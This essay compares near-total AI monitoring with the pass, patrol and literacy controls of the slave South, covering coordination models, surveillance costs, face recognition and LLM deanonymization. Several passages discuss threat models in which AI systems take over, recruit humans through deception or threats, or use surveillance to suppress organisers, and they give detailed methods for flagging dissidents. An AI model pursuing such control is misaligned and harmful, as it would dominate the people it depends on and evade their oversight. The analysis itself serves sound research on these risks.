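# Near-total AI monitoring of communication compared with the leaky controls of the past

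## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In the slave states of the American South, an enslaved person who left the owner's land usually needed a pass, a handwritten note with a name, a destination and a time of return. A patroller who stopped someone at night had to judge by lantern light whether the owner had written the note and whether it described the person carrying it. He might never have seen the handwriting or the person before. A system that matches the traveller's face to a name, logs everywhere the traveller has been that month and stores every message the traveller has written would not need the note.

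Rulers who lived on the labour of the people they ruled generally tried to stop them from acting together by restricting reading and writing, travel, meetings and identity papers. These restrictions leaked, because people passed news by word of mouth, forged papers and met out of sight. How much of that leakage depended on rulers not knowing what people were doing? If a ruler could have cheaply read every message, checked every identity and followed every movement, some of these evasions would have failed and others might still have worked. Which ones is a question about both history and AI, because AI makes monitoring on this scale affordable and might one day do it for its own ends rather than a ruler's.

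The *controller* is whoever does the monitoring, whether a slaveholding class, a state, a prison, or an AI system acting for itself. Its *three powers* are reading every message, authenticating every identity and tracking every movement, all at low cost. Low cost is part of the definition because police forces could always open a particular letter or follow a particular man, but they could not do this to everybody. Authenticating means establishing who a person is by checking a physical feature, such as a face or fingerprint, against a register, so that a borrowed document no longer helps. *Near-total monitoring* means having all three powers over almost everyone, almost all the time. The present-day systems that come closest still have costs and error rates.

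An *escape route* is a way controlled people coordinated or got away despite the controls. Three of them matter most. An *oral network* is a chain of people who pass news and plans by speech and leave no written record. *Forgery* is making, altering or borrowing papers to pass as someone else or as someone with permission. An *unsupervised gathering* is a meeting where the controller has no observer or sensor. Pairing each route with one power, such as forgery with authentication, works only partly. For example, a coachman who carries news by speech between two farms leaves nothing to read, but tracking would expose him because he travels along a road. Past controllers could also learn what people said through *informers*, members of the controlled group who reported to them.

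### Why acting together is the weak point

Enslaved people on a large plantation outnumbered the whites who ran it, as prisoners outnumber guards. But greater numbers help only when people act together. A labourer who stops work alone is whipped, whereas if everyone stops, the controller has too many people to punish and no harvest.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) made this precise. A person's threshold is the number, or the share, of others who must act before that person will. People with a threshold of zero act even if nobody else does. Granovetter's main example was a riot, where joining gets safer as the crowd grows because the chance of arrest falls. Strikes work the same way. Workers in vulnerable jobs have more to fear from being one of only a few strikers, so they should have higher thresholds.

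Ten labourers are deciding whether to stop work. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must stop before they will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The labourer with threshold 0 stops, which is enough for the one with threshold 1 to stop, and so on until all ten have stopped. If the second labourer had a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the first would still stop, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two others, so no one else would stop. Granovetter's version had 100 people in a square, and the same change to one of them cut the riot from 100 people to 1. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

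A controller can produce gaps like this on purpose, or get them for free by frightening people:

| Thresholds of the labourers | How many stop work |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 (the labourer with threshold 4 is in jail) | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 (fear has raised every threshold by one) | 0 |

In general, if F(x) is the share of the group with thresholds of x or lower and r(t) is the share acting at time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process comes to rest where F(r) = r. In the third row of the table, the controller has left the instigator alone and jailed the person who linked the bold to the cautious. This row is the interesting one for monitoring because the controller would need to know a good deal about what everybody was thinking to pick that person out.

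The model assumes that people want to join once enough others have. Each person might still rather let others take the risk, which economists call a free-rider problem. In that case, talking is not enough without some reward or penalty. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) treats rebellion as a coordination problem, in which each person is more willing to take part when more others do. He adds that penalizing shirkers is also a coordination problem, because people have to join in imposing the penalties.

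### What people hide and what they know about each other

Everyone in Granovetter's crowd can count who has joined, but people under a hostile ruler mostly have to guess, and they have reasons to mislead one another. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, sought to explain why the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised nearly everybody. A CIA study of Iran in September 1977 concluded that the Shah's position was very secure, sixteen months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. In Switzerland, a few weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted that his generation would not live to see the revolution.

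Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the public preference they show to others. In the model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for being known to hold a view against the discomfort of professing a view they do not hold. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is too small to matter. Supporting the government becomes more advantageous the more people seem to support it, so someone who hates the government may keep cheering for it while the opposition looks weak. Those who hate it most switch first, because they find pretending most uncomfortable. Their switch makes the opposition look bigger, which brings over the next group. Each person has a threshold, the apparent size of the opposition at which they would switch. Because nobody can see these thresholds, a government with little private support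 can look unshakeable until a minor shock starts the switching.

In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran said that if people had their preferences written on their foreheads, nobody would have had trouble seeing that Russians were about to topple the Romanovs. A controller that reads every message sees only some of those preferences, because people who know their messages are read will hide their preferences there too. Reading therefore works best on people who don't know about it or have grown careless. Monitoring also informs only the ruler, so members of the public still have to guess at each other's preferences, which they could read for themselves on foreheads.

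People have to guess what others know and expect, as well as who hates the government. Chwe calls a fact *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Coordination requires common knowledge because each person's decision depends on what the others expect. For example, when the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of a loaf of bread in 1977, major riots broke out. Afterwards it gradually shrank the loaves and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Any buyer could notice the change but couldn't tell how many others had. Chwe gives the same reason for censors' interest in mass meetings, publications, flags and even graffiti, since each person who sees them can tell that others have seen them too.

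Who knows whom also matters, as a four-person example in the same book shows. Each person will act if at least three people do, herself included, and each tells her friends so. If the friendships form a square, Ann knows Beth and Dora but not Cleo, while Beth and Dora both know Cleo but not each other. Ann knows that she, Beth and Dora are willing, which makes three. But she doesn't know whether Cleo is willing, and if Cleo isn't, Beth will know of only two willing people and stay at home. So Ann stays at home. The other three reason the same way, and nobody acts although all four are willing. With the same number of friendships, Ann, Beth and Cleo could instead all know one another, and Dora just one of them. Ann, Beth and Cleo would then each know that the other two had heard what she had heard, and those three would act.

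Chwe (1996) concluded from models of this sort that cliques create the common knowledge that collective action needs, and that the classic bandwagon models overstate how fragile such action is. He cites some field evidence from the sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. People with a close tie to another potential participant were more likely to take part, while loose ties made no difference. (Having friends who marched also helped to predict who joined the Leipzig demonstrations of 1989.) The effect of close ties in Mississippi vanished once McAdam and a colleague allowed for membership of organisations. Chwe reads this as a sign that close ties and membership both measure whether someone belongs to a group whose members know of each other's willingness. If that is right, an unsupervised gathering creates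 common knowledge better than an oral network does, because people in one room see each other hear the news, while a person in a chain knows only who told him and whom he told.

Restrictions on AI models show some signs of the same concern with coordination. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten language models, varying the political slant of a request and how much it would help people act together. Chinese-developed models refused requests for help with mobilising more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and favoured the government. They also refused some requests for plain criticism, so the distinction is not sharp, and the experiments cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern.

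### A controller that needs workers

*Labour dependence* is a controller's need for the work of the people it controls. A ruler who needs nothing from people can expel or kill them, but one who needs their work has to keep them alive and let them move about and talk at least enough to do it, which gives them chances to evade control. Slaveholders depended on labour in this way, and so would an AI system without enough robots.

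In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI: a population of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could go on making copies of itself if every human died. Cotra thinks this might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, expects it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. Until then AI needs people, and Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of them to sustain today's systems.

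Some people find AI's dependence on humans reassuring. AI Impacts, a research group, published the argument that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because it runs on electricity from power plants that people operate. On this view, humans keep some control over AI for as long as it needs them, which by Lee's estimate is a long time. The argument is strong against one scenario, in which an AI suddenly kills everyone before it has built replacements for them.

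Rulers who need people's work can still dominate them. Slaveholders depended on enslaved labour for most of what they sold, yet slavery lasted more than two centuries in North America. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and describes how they might first recruit human allies through promises, deception or threats. In the forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI similarly takes power in one country with human cooperation, builds its robots there, and only then attacks the rest of the world.

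Both sides can agree that the need exists, but they disagree about whether the workers could use it. A power-plant crew has leverage only if enough crews stop at once, so thresholds and common knowledge matter here too. In their debate, Cotra and Lee imagined people who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but doubted that people would put up with it. Lee may be right, but people would still need some way to agree to refuse, and the earpiece is a case of *AI mediation*, in which an AI system carries, translates, summarises, filters or overhears what people say to each other.

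Lee expects such an economy to need tens of millions of people, scattered wherever mines or cables need workers. A workforce that large is hard to replace, but people so far apart would have to coordinate over long-distance channels, the ones a controller can most easily read. Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would start to matter a great deal.

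None of this requires an AI with aims of its own. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, describes a totalitarian state that uses AI to watch for opposition, and a dictator who leaves an AI in charge of the army and the surveillance system so that it pursues the same goals after the dictator's death. Internal resistance helped bring down such regimes in the past, and AI might weaken it. The organisation roughly estimates the chance of a regime that lasts indefinitely at below 1%. Soldiers, clerks and guards can also refuse a human ruler's orders, a weakness that an AI controller with enough machines might not have.

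### Replaying the past

A *replay* goes through a historical episode again with each of the three powers added separately and everything else held fixed. For example, a man walks to the next county on a pass that a literate friend has written for him. If the patrol gains the power to read every message, the pass still works, because the patroller would have read it anyway and it says what it should. If the patrol gains the power to authenticate instead, the pass fails at the first check, because the register shows no permission in his name. If it gains only tracking, the patroller lets him through, but his absence shows up when he fails to turn back. Adding the powers separately is slow, but it can reveal that a single one would have been enough.

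Holding everything else fixed is also the method's main weakness, because watched people change what they do. Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design from the late eighteenth century, relies on this. The cells form a ring around a central tower, from which guards can see every prisoner without being seen. Prisoners who cannot tell whether a guard is looking must behave as if one always is, and on a common reading, which Chwe discusses, they end up policing themselves. If the man with the forged pass knew about the register, he probably wouldn't set out with the pass. He might travel through the woods, send word through someone whose journeys attract no notice, or give up. The replay shows that the forged pass stops working, but not which of these he would have chosen.

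Conspicuous monitoring can even help the people under it. Joseph Ragen, who ran Stateville prison in Illinois from 1936 to 1961, used to point out to visitors that every prisoner could see the guard in the central tower, and could see when his back was turned. Chwe argues that if prisoners seized a tower like that, everyone in the cell house would know it at once and know that the others knew. If a monitoring system fails in full view of the people it monitors, they could gain the common knowledge it had prevented.

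Hindsight can also mislead. Kuran argues that historians of revolution systematically overestimate what the people involved could have known. Anyone who replays a revolt already knows which conversation mattered, but the controller would have had to pick it out from a million others without being overwhelmed by *false alarms*, the innocent people and messages that monitoring flags as dangerous.

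## Reading, identifying and tracking everyone: cost and accuracy in 2026

Police forces could record phone calls long before they could afford to listen to many of them. In *AI and Spying* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which shows where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, from spying, which reveals what they said. Surveillance became cheap once phones, bank cards and email providers routinely logged places, purchases and contacts. Spying stayed expensive because someone still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them.

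In University of Arizona News' *Are we talking less?*, the psychologist Matthias Mehl explained that he and fellow psychologist Valeria Pfeifer put the average at about 12,700 spoken words a day, based on 2,200 people in 22 studies. At 150 words a minute, that is about 85 minutes of talk. A human listener on an eight-hour shift could cover five or six people, so monitoring 340 million Americans would take around 60 million listeners, more than a third of the country's workers. Governments searched for keywords instead, a method Schneier calls coarse and easy to bypass.

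A language model can do the listeners' work, such as summarizing an hour-long meeting in a page or sorting millions of conversations by topic. Schneier argued this in 2023 in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, though he conceded that the tools missed important things and got others wrong. Human listeners make such mistakes too, and they can't be copied by the million as a model can.

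If someone does something unexpected, a controller can also search stored conversations for whoever told them to do it. Schneier suggests mapping a hidden organisation by looking for a person who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing who those instructions are passed on to. Such searches could also help identify the labourer who links the bold to the cautious, provided people had talked about their doubts where the controller could hear.

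### What it would cost to read everything

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated the cost of having AI watch every security camera in America. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens a frame. (Tokens are the pieces into which a model breaks text and images.) Fairly good open models cost about $0.10 per million tokens. Each camera would produce 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which would cost $315 to process. The total for the country would be $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

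The same method works for speech. At 12,700 words a day, a person speaks 4.6 million words a year, or about 6.2 million tokens. At the same price per token, it would cost 62 cents for a model to read them.

| | Every US camera | Every word spoken in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 100 million cameras | 340 million people |
| Tokens per source per year | 3.15 billion | 6.2 million |
| Cost per source per year | $315 | $0.62 |
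| Total per year | $31.5 billion | $210 million |

Reading the words therefore costs about 1/150 as much as watching the cameras. The speech figure is probably a little high, since babies don't talk and, according to UMKC's *New paper* (2026), the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year from 2005 to 2019.

The camera figure is less certain. A court brief quoted in the forum post *I want the deal that the US government got* counted about 70 million US cameras in 2018, which would lower the cost to $22 billion. The frame rate affects the cost more. Two people can pass an envelope and walk apart in under ten seconds, and checking a frame every second would cost $315 billion. Patel also expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, so by 2030 watching every camera might cost less than remodelling the White House. Even if the price fell half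 as fast, reading would soon no longer be the main expense.

Both calculations leave out collecting the images and words, which would be expensive. The cameras in the brief are in airports, car parks and shopfronts, and have many different owners. Most conversations are not recorded, though phones and smart speakers could record them. For written messages, service providers already hold much of what a controller would want, and Patel argues that the US government can buy or obtain such data in bulk and read it without a warrant. End-to-end encryption prevents the provider from reading a message's text, so the controller would have to take it from the phone itself.

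Speech also needs transcribing. Americans talk for about 175 billion hours a year. At an assumed one cent an hour, transcription would cost $1.75 billion, eight times as much as reading the transcripts. At ten cents, it would cost more than half as much as Patel's cameras. Typed messages need no transcription, so a controller with a limited budget would start with those, and with places like prisons that already record calls.

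Storage needs depend on what the controller keeps. A year of the nation's speech as plain text would fit on about 500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The camera stills, at 100 kilobytes each, would fill about 1.6 million such drives, so a sensible controller would keep only a model's written notes on most of the footage. The cost of acting on what the system finds falls least, because someone still has to go in person.

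### Faces, fingerprints and voices

Most of what is known about the accuracy of face matching comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests companies' software on large collections of photographs. In a search test, the software gets a new photo and looks for the same person in a gallery of known people. It can miss someone who is in the gallery or match a stranger to someone in it. Raising the similarity score required for a match produces fewer false matches but more misses.

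NIST reported in 2019 that the best face recognition programs, searching good portraits of 12 million people, failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of searches. Ageing, injuries and poor pictures explained most of the failures. For at least 5% of images, the program often ranked the right person first but with a score so weak that a human had to decide whether the match was real. By July 2024 the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% on a stricter test, which allowed false matches in only one in a thousand searches for people who weren't in the database, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

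The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in the 12-million-person search and had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Its American competitor ROC (2025) reported searching a gallery of that size in 1.45 seconds. Companies advertise their best results, but NIST designs and scores the tests.

A patroller checking someone's pass has an easier job than this, because he only needs to compare the person's face with the register's photo for the name on the pass. NIST grades this kind of check with the software set to wrongly accept one pair of strangers in a million. Someone using a stranger's papers would almost never get through by chance, but a twin might, and so might anyone who got his own photo into the register under another name.

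Fingerprints are even more reliable, if people will touch a sensor. When matching index fingers, Idemia's software missed the right person in three of every 10,000 searches, with a false match rate of 0.1% or less, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. Voices are harder to identify. NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996, but those tests measure how well software can tell whether a particular speaker is talking in a recording, so they give no error rate comparable to that of a search through 12 million faces. A cold or a bad line also changes how a voice sounds, and AI can imitate it. A controller would do better to treat voice as a clue and check it against the phone's owner and location.

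Street cameras work with worse pictures than border desks, and the best public figures for them come from London. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the city's police scanned more than three million faces from vans and compared them with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts and 962 arrests. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, counts 2,077 alerts, 2,067 of them correct. Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force told the BBC that this sample was too small to be significant (*'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*).

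Those figures leave out wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert, and nobody can count them. A watchlist is also much smaller than a register of the whole population, and each extra face on the list adds another chance of a false match. Still, on an ordinary street, among people who weren't posing for the camera, the software wrongly flagged only about one face in 300,000. The force has since tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, where a six-month pilot led to more than 170 arrests, according to *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

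### Anonymous writing

People who write under false names have relied on investigators being too busy to look for them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well that still protects them. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave up on the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, investigating 100,000 anonymous critics would cost a government at most $400,000.

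Lermen and colleagues also built a method for larger numbers of accounts. A model first extracts personal details, such as jobs, cities and hobbies, from someone's posts. The software then finds the 100 most similar profiles, a model picks the likeliest, and a stronger model checks the choice and rates its confidence. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that 90% of the returned matches were right. At that threshold, the method identified 68% of people in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55% in a pool of 89,000. Extending the trend to 100 million accounts gives about 27%, but this is a long extrapolation.

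In another test they split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and mixed them into a pool of 10,000 profiles. The best version of the method correctly matched the two sets for a third of the users, and only 1% of the matches it made were wrong. Abandoning an account and opening a new one therefore protects anonymity less than it seems to. Disguising one's writing style wouldn't help much either, because the method relies mainly on what people reveal about themselves.

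The Hacker News users had published their own names, however, and Lermen and colleagues warn that real pseudonymous accounts are harder to identify. People who write more are also easier to identify. Among Reddit users who discussed films, the method identified 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single notice with a time and a place gives the method very little evidence of who wrote it, although the controller may still be able to trace the phone that sent it.

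### Following people's movements

For anyone who carries a phone, tracking is more complete than reading or identifying. Removing names from location records does little to hide whose they are. In a mobile phone dataset that Lermen and colleagues cite, four records of where and when a person was were enough to single out 95% of people.

A location log can also reveal attempts to evade tracking. Schneier's example is a search for pairs of phones that move towards each other, switch off, and switch on again an hour later while moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting. That search would miss two people who left their phones at home, because their phones would look like those of people who had stayed in. To catch them, the controller would need another sensor along their route.

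One such sensor is the number-plate reader, a roadside camera that records each passing plate and the time. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six systems from six countries, including Flock Safety's readers in the United States, for features that help authoritarian rule. It found such features in both centralised and fragmented systems. A fragmented system spreads responsibility so widely that nobody has to answer for misuse. Near-total monitoring might therefore begin as separate town, shop and police cameras that somebody later learns to search together.

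Searching surveillance video has become much easier. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), Schneier quotes a Financial Times report on tools that let intelligence officers describe what they want in plain language, such as two men handing a bag to each other, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a recently repainted vehicle. Older tools allowed only a few dozen preset searches. Several of these examples target precautions people take to avoid being tracked, so a precaution can now attract the attention it was meant to avoid. The report gives no error rates, and many people change clothes several times a day for ordinary reasons, such as going to the gym after work.

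Coverage remains the weak point. Plate readers record only vehicles, and cameras cluster where there is property to protect or traffic to manage. A person crossing farmland on foot at night without a phone is still hard to follow in most countries.

### When almost everyone is innocent

Suppose a controller watches 300 million people, of whom 30,000 are organising against it. If its system flags 99% of the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 29,700 organisers and about 300,000 other people, so only about 9% of the people it flags are organisers.

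In general, if π is the share of organisers in the population, d the share of them the system detects and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). (Lermen and colleagues use the same formula with an extra term for cases where the software picks the wrong person although the right one is in the pool.) With one organiser in 10,000 people, nearly everything depends on f:

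| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 million | 1% |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50% |
| 0.0003% | 900 | 97% |

Improving detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change any row. Repeating the test would flag more innocent people. If the system reassessed everyone each day and its errors were random, it would flag about 30% of innocent people at least once in a year.

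The last row uses the false-alarm rate of the London police cameras, and those cameras also show what the formula means in practice. In 2026 the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, the same rate as the vans had. Yet more than 99% of the vans' alerts were right and none of the stations' were. The vans went to high-crime areas and found 2,067 matches, while the station cameras found no one on their list. (One false alert is too few to fix a rate, but the contrast in correct alerts is large.)

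An error rate of 0.0003% is not a realistic expectation for a system that looks for organisers. NIST can mark face recognition software right or wrong because a face either belongs to a listed person or doesn't, but someone who complains about the harvest may not have decided yet whether to organise a strike. The 99% and 0.1% in the example are assumptions, and probably generous ones.

A controller could tolerate a 9% hit rate, though, if a second check is cheap. Suppose this check keeps 95% of the flagged organisers and only 1% of the flagged innocent people. That leaves about 28,200 organisers and 3,000 others, so 90% of the remaining flags are right. If an AI investigation costs $1 to $4 a person, as it did for Lermen and colleagues, checking all 330,000 people would cost at most about $1.3 million. When they required 99% of matches to be right, similarity search alone found 4% of the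 people, and adding a second step, in which a model reasoned about the candidates, raised this to 45%.

A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a novelist discusses a fictional uprising by email, a second reader of those emails will probably be alarmed too. Evidence of another kind, such as where the novelist goes at night, would resolve the suspicion, so a controller that can read, identify and track people can check suspicions much better than one that can only read.

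Organisers also talk to one another, which most people flagged by mistake do not. Suppose everyone is in regular touch with 100 people and the system has flagged about 0.11% of the population. Only about one innocent person in 180 will have two or more flagged contacts, while an organiser who deals with ten other organisers will have around ten. If the controller keeps only suspects with at least two flagged contacts, about 1,700 innocent people and nearly all the organisers remain, and about 95% of the remaining flags are correct.

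Real mistakes cluster more than this because friends share jokes and slang, and a joke that the system misclassifies could lead it to flag a whole football club. The organisers could make themselves harder to find by keeping few contacts, but they would then be less able to create common knowledge. Chwe found that cliques do that best, and cliques are also the easiest groups to find by following links.

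Some controllers would not care about arresting innocent people and would skip the second look. That could work for an occasional purge, but not as a daily routine. Arresting all 330,000 people flagged would remove about one person in 900, which even a controller that depends on their labour could withstand once. The arrests would still deter people, because an organiser would face a 99% chance of arrest and a bystander a 0.1% chance, so keeping quiet would be much safer. If the controller arrested everyone newly flagged each day, a bystander's chance of arrest over a year would rise to about 30%, and obedience would offer much less protection. The controller would also lose 300,000 workers a day.

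### Suppliers that say no

A controller that doesn't build its own AI has to get it from a supplier, which may object to some uses. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports.

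A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had presented evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the majority thought it reasonable to fear another refusal during a military operation, as the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

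The Pentagon can still buy from Anthropic's competitors. Patel praises Anthropic's refusal for helping to set a norm, but doubts that refusals can work for long. He expects that by 2028, models anyone can download will be good enough to take notes on a camera feed, and a government running its own copy would not need any company's permission.

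## The slave South: passes, patrols and forged papers

Slaveholders in the American South tried to control movement with handwritten passes and mounted patrols. Virginia's first pass laws, from 1642, applied to poor whites, such as Irish servants who ran away before their contracts ended. A pass law only for enslaved people followed in 1680, according to the civil liberties site Privacy SOS, which draws on *The Soft Cage*, Christian Parenti's history of American surveillance.

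Later slave codes usually dealt with passes in one of their first sections. According to Monaghan's *Reading for the Enslaved, Writing for the Free* (2000), a pass had to state the bearer's name, the home plantation, and the date and time of the absence. The owner or a responsible employee had to sign it. South Carolina's code of 1740 included a model form. Enslaved people also needed a ticket to buy or sell goods, though in Florida they could buy brooms and baskets without one. A North Carolina law, reprinted in Learning for Justice's *Laws of North Carolina*, required a pass to name the permitted places but let a patrol excuse someone who seemed to be going to or from preaching.

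Any white person could demand to see a pass, but patrols did the regular checking. Georgia set them up in 1757, in groups of up to seven who rode the roads at night in districts twelve miles square, according to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Slave Patrols*. In Florida, the *Act of the Territorial Legislative Council Regarding Slave Patrols, February 11, 1834*, published by Florida Memory, required each patrol to ride at least once a fortnight and allowed patrollers to give up to 29 lashes to anyone they found off the plantation in suspicious circumstances without a ticket or a white companion. A pass also gave its bearer some protection, because a white man who beat someone carrying a lawful ticket owed the slaveholder $50.

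Florida required patrols to ride only once every two weeks. If a patrol did the minimum, someone who slipped out on a random night had a 13 in 14 chance of choosing a night when it wasn't riding. Captains could call their men out more often, but a grand jury in Greene County, Georgia, complained that the county's patrols were lax. Much of the duty fell on whites who owned no slaves and often resented the work. In Florida a man who missed patrol was fined $2 unless he sent an able-bodied white man aged 18 to 45 in his place. By 1819 Savannah was paying its watchmen a dollar a night.

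### Why the passes leaked

Early passes did not describe the bearer, so one person could use a pass written for another. Enslaved people visiting another plantation without permission could also claim to live there. After the Stono Rebellion, a revolt near Charleston in 1739, South Carolina legislators proposed that planters supply lists of all their enslaved men so that patrols could call each one by name. The lists would have exposed invented names, but a visitor could still have used the name of a resident who was asleep in another cabin.

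Monaghan explains that colonial children learned to read print first and handwriting later, if at all, so some patrollers probably struggled to read the handwritten passes they were supposed to check.

Owners also needed enslaved people to travel. They sent them on errands, hired them out to other employers, and let many find their own work in return for a share of the wages. Moses Grandy described one such arrangement in his 1844 memoir, which MDWiki's *Slave pass* quotes. A man who paid 70 to 90 dollars a year for Grandy's labour gave him a pass to look for jobs himself. Grandy paid the man 20 or 30 dollars more than that and lived on the rest of his earnings. Both gained, and Grandy also escaped floggings. But such arrangements put more unfamiliar Black travellers on the road with good reason to be there, and patrollers who detained them for long cost somebody income.

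Charleston tried to solve the problem of forged passes in 1783 with numbered metal badges for people who hired themselves out. A badge was harder to forge than a written pass, though a runaway could still borrow or steal one.

### Keeping people from writing

South Carolina's code of 1740, passed in response to the Stono Rebellion, set a fine of £100 for teaching an enslaved person to write or employing one as a scribe, but it did not ban teaching reading. Three years later an Anglican clergyman opened a school in Charles Town (now Charleston) that lasted until 1768. An enslaved teacher named Harry taught as many as 70 pupils there to read the Bible. Georgia copied the ban on writing in 1755 and in 1770 extended it to reading handwriting. That would have kept enslaved people from reading their owners' letters, but they could still lawfully learn to read print.

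Monaghan argues that colonists thought reading made people Christian and Christianity made them docile, whereas writing let them make their own passes. Slaveholders turned against reading only from about 1820, as they grew more afraid of abolitionist pamphlets, gatherings and revolts. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black clothes dealer in Boston, published an appeal to free all slaves, and sixty copies reached Savannah. That December Georgia became the first state to ban teaching any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write. By 1834 five states had banned teaching enslaved people either skill.

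The two bans therefore had different purposes. The ban on writing protected the pass, the main way to check a stranger's permission. Legislators banned reading because slaveholders could not intercept every message. They expected some pamphlets to get through whatever they did, so they tried to ensure that the recipients could not read them.

Florida, Kentucky, Maryland, Missouri and Mississippi never passed such laws, and elsewhere few white teachers came to trial. Alabama punished forgery as well as teaching. Social History for Every Classroom's *Selections from Alabama's Laws Governing Slaves* lists a fine of $250 to $500 for teaching, and 50 lashes for an enslaved person who wrote someone a pass or free paper. A free Black person who did the same got 39 lashes and had to leave the state.

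Of 2,661 people advertised as runaways in North Carolina between 1775 and 1840, owners described 96 men and 3 women (3.7%) as able to write a pass. Owners did not always know, so the true share was probably higher. Monaghan reports estimates that 5 to 10% of all enslaved people could read, but calls them a guess at best. Advertisers tended to associate writing with forged passes and to call people who could read "artful", according to TIME's *How Learning to Read Led Slaves to Freedom*. Ivan McDougle, an early historian of slavery in Kentucky, wrote that the more a slave learned, the more likely he was to run away. Nearly a century later, The Junto's *The Art of Absconding* (2015) still described the influence of literacy on escapes as understudied.

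Even 3.7% is enough to spoil a pass system, because one writer can supply a whole neighbourhood.

### Frederick Douglass's forged passes, 1836

Frederick Douglass, later the most famous abolitionist to have escaped slavery, learned to write as a boy in Baltimore, hoping to write his own pass one day. He copied the letters marked on ships' timbers and challenged white boys to write better than he could so that they would show him how.

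Douglass got the chance in 1836, while working for William Freeland, a farmer near St. Michael's, Maryland, who had hired him from his owner, Thomas Auld. His 1855 autobiography, *My Bondage and My Freedom*, describes how he persuaded five other men to join an escape. They planned to take a neighbour's canoe on the Saturday night before Easter, paddle 70 miles to the head of Chesapeake Bay, and walk north from there. Any white man could stop and arrest them on land, but in a canoe they might look like fishermen working for a master.

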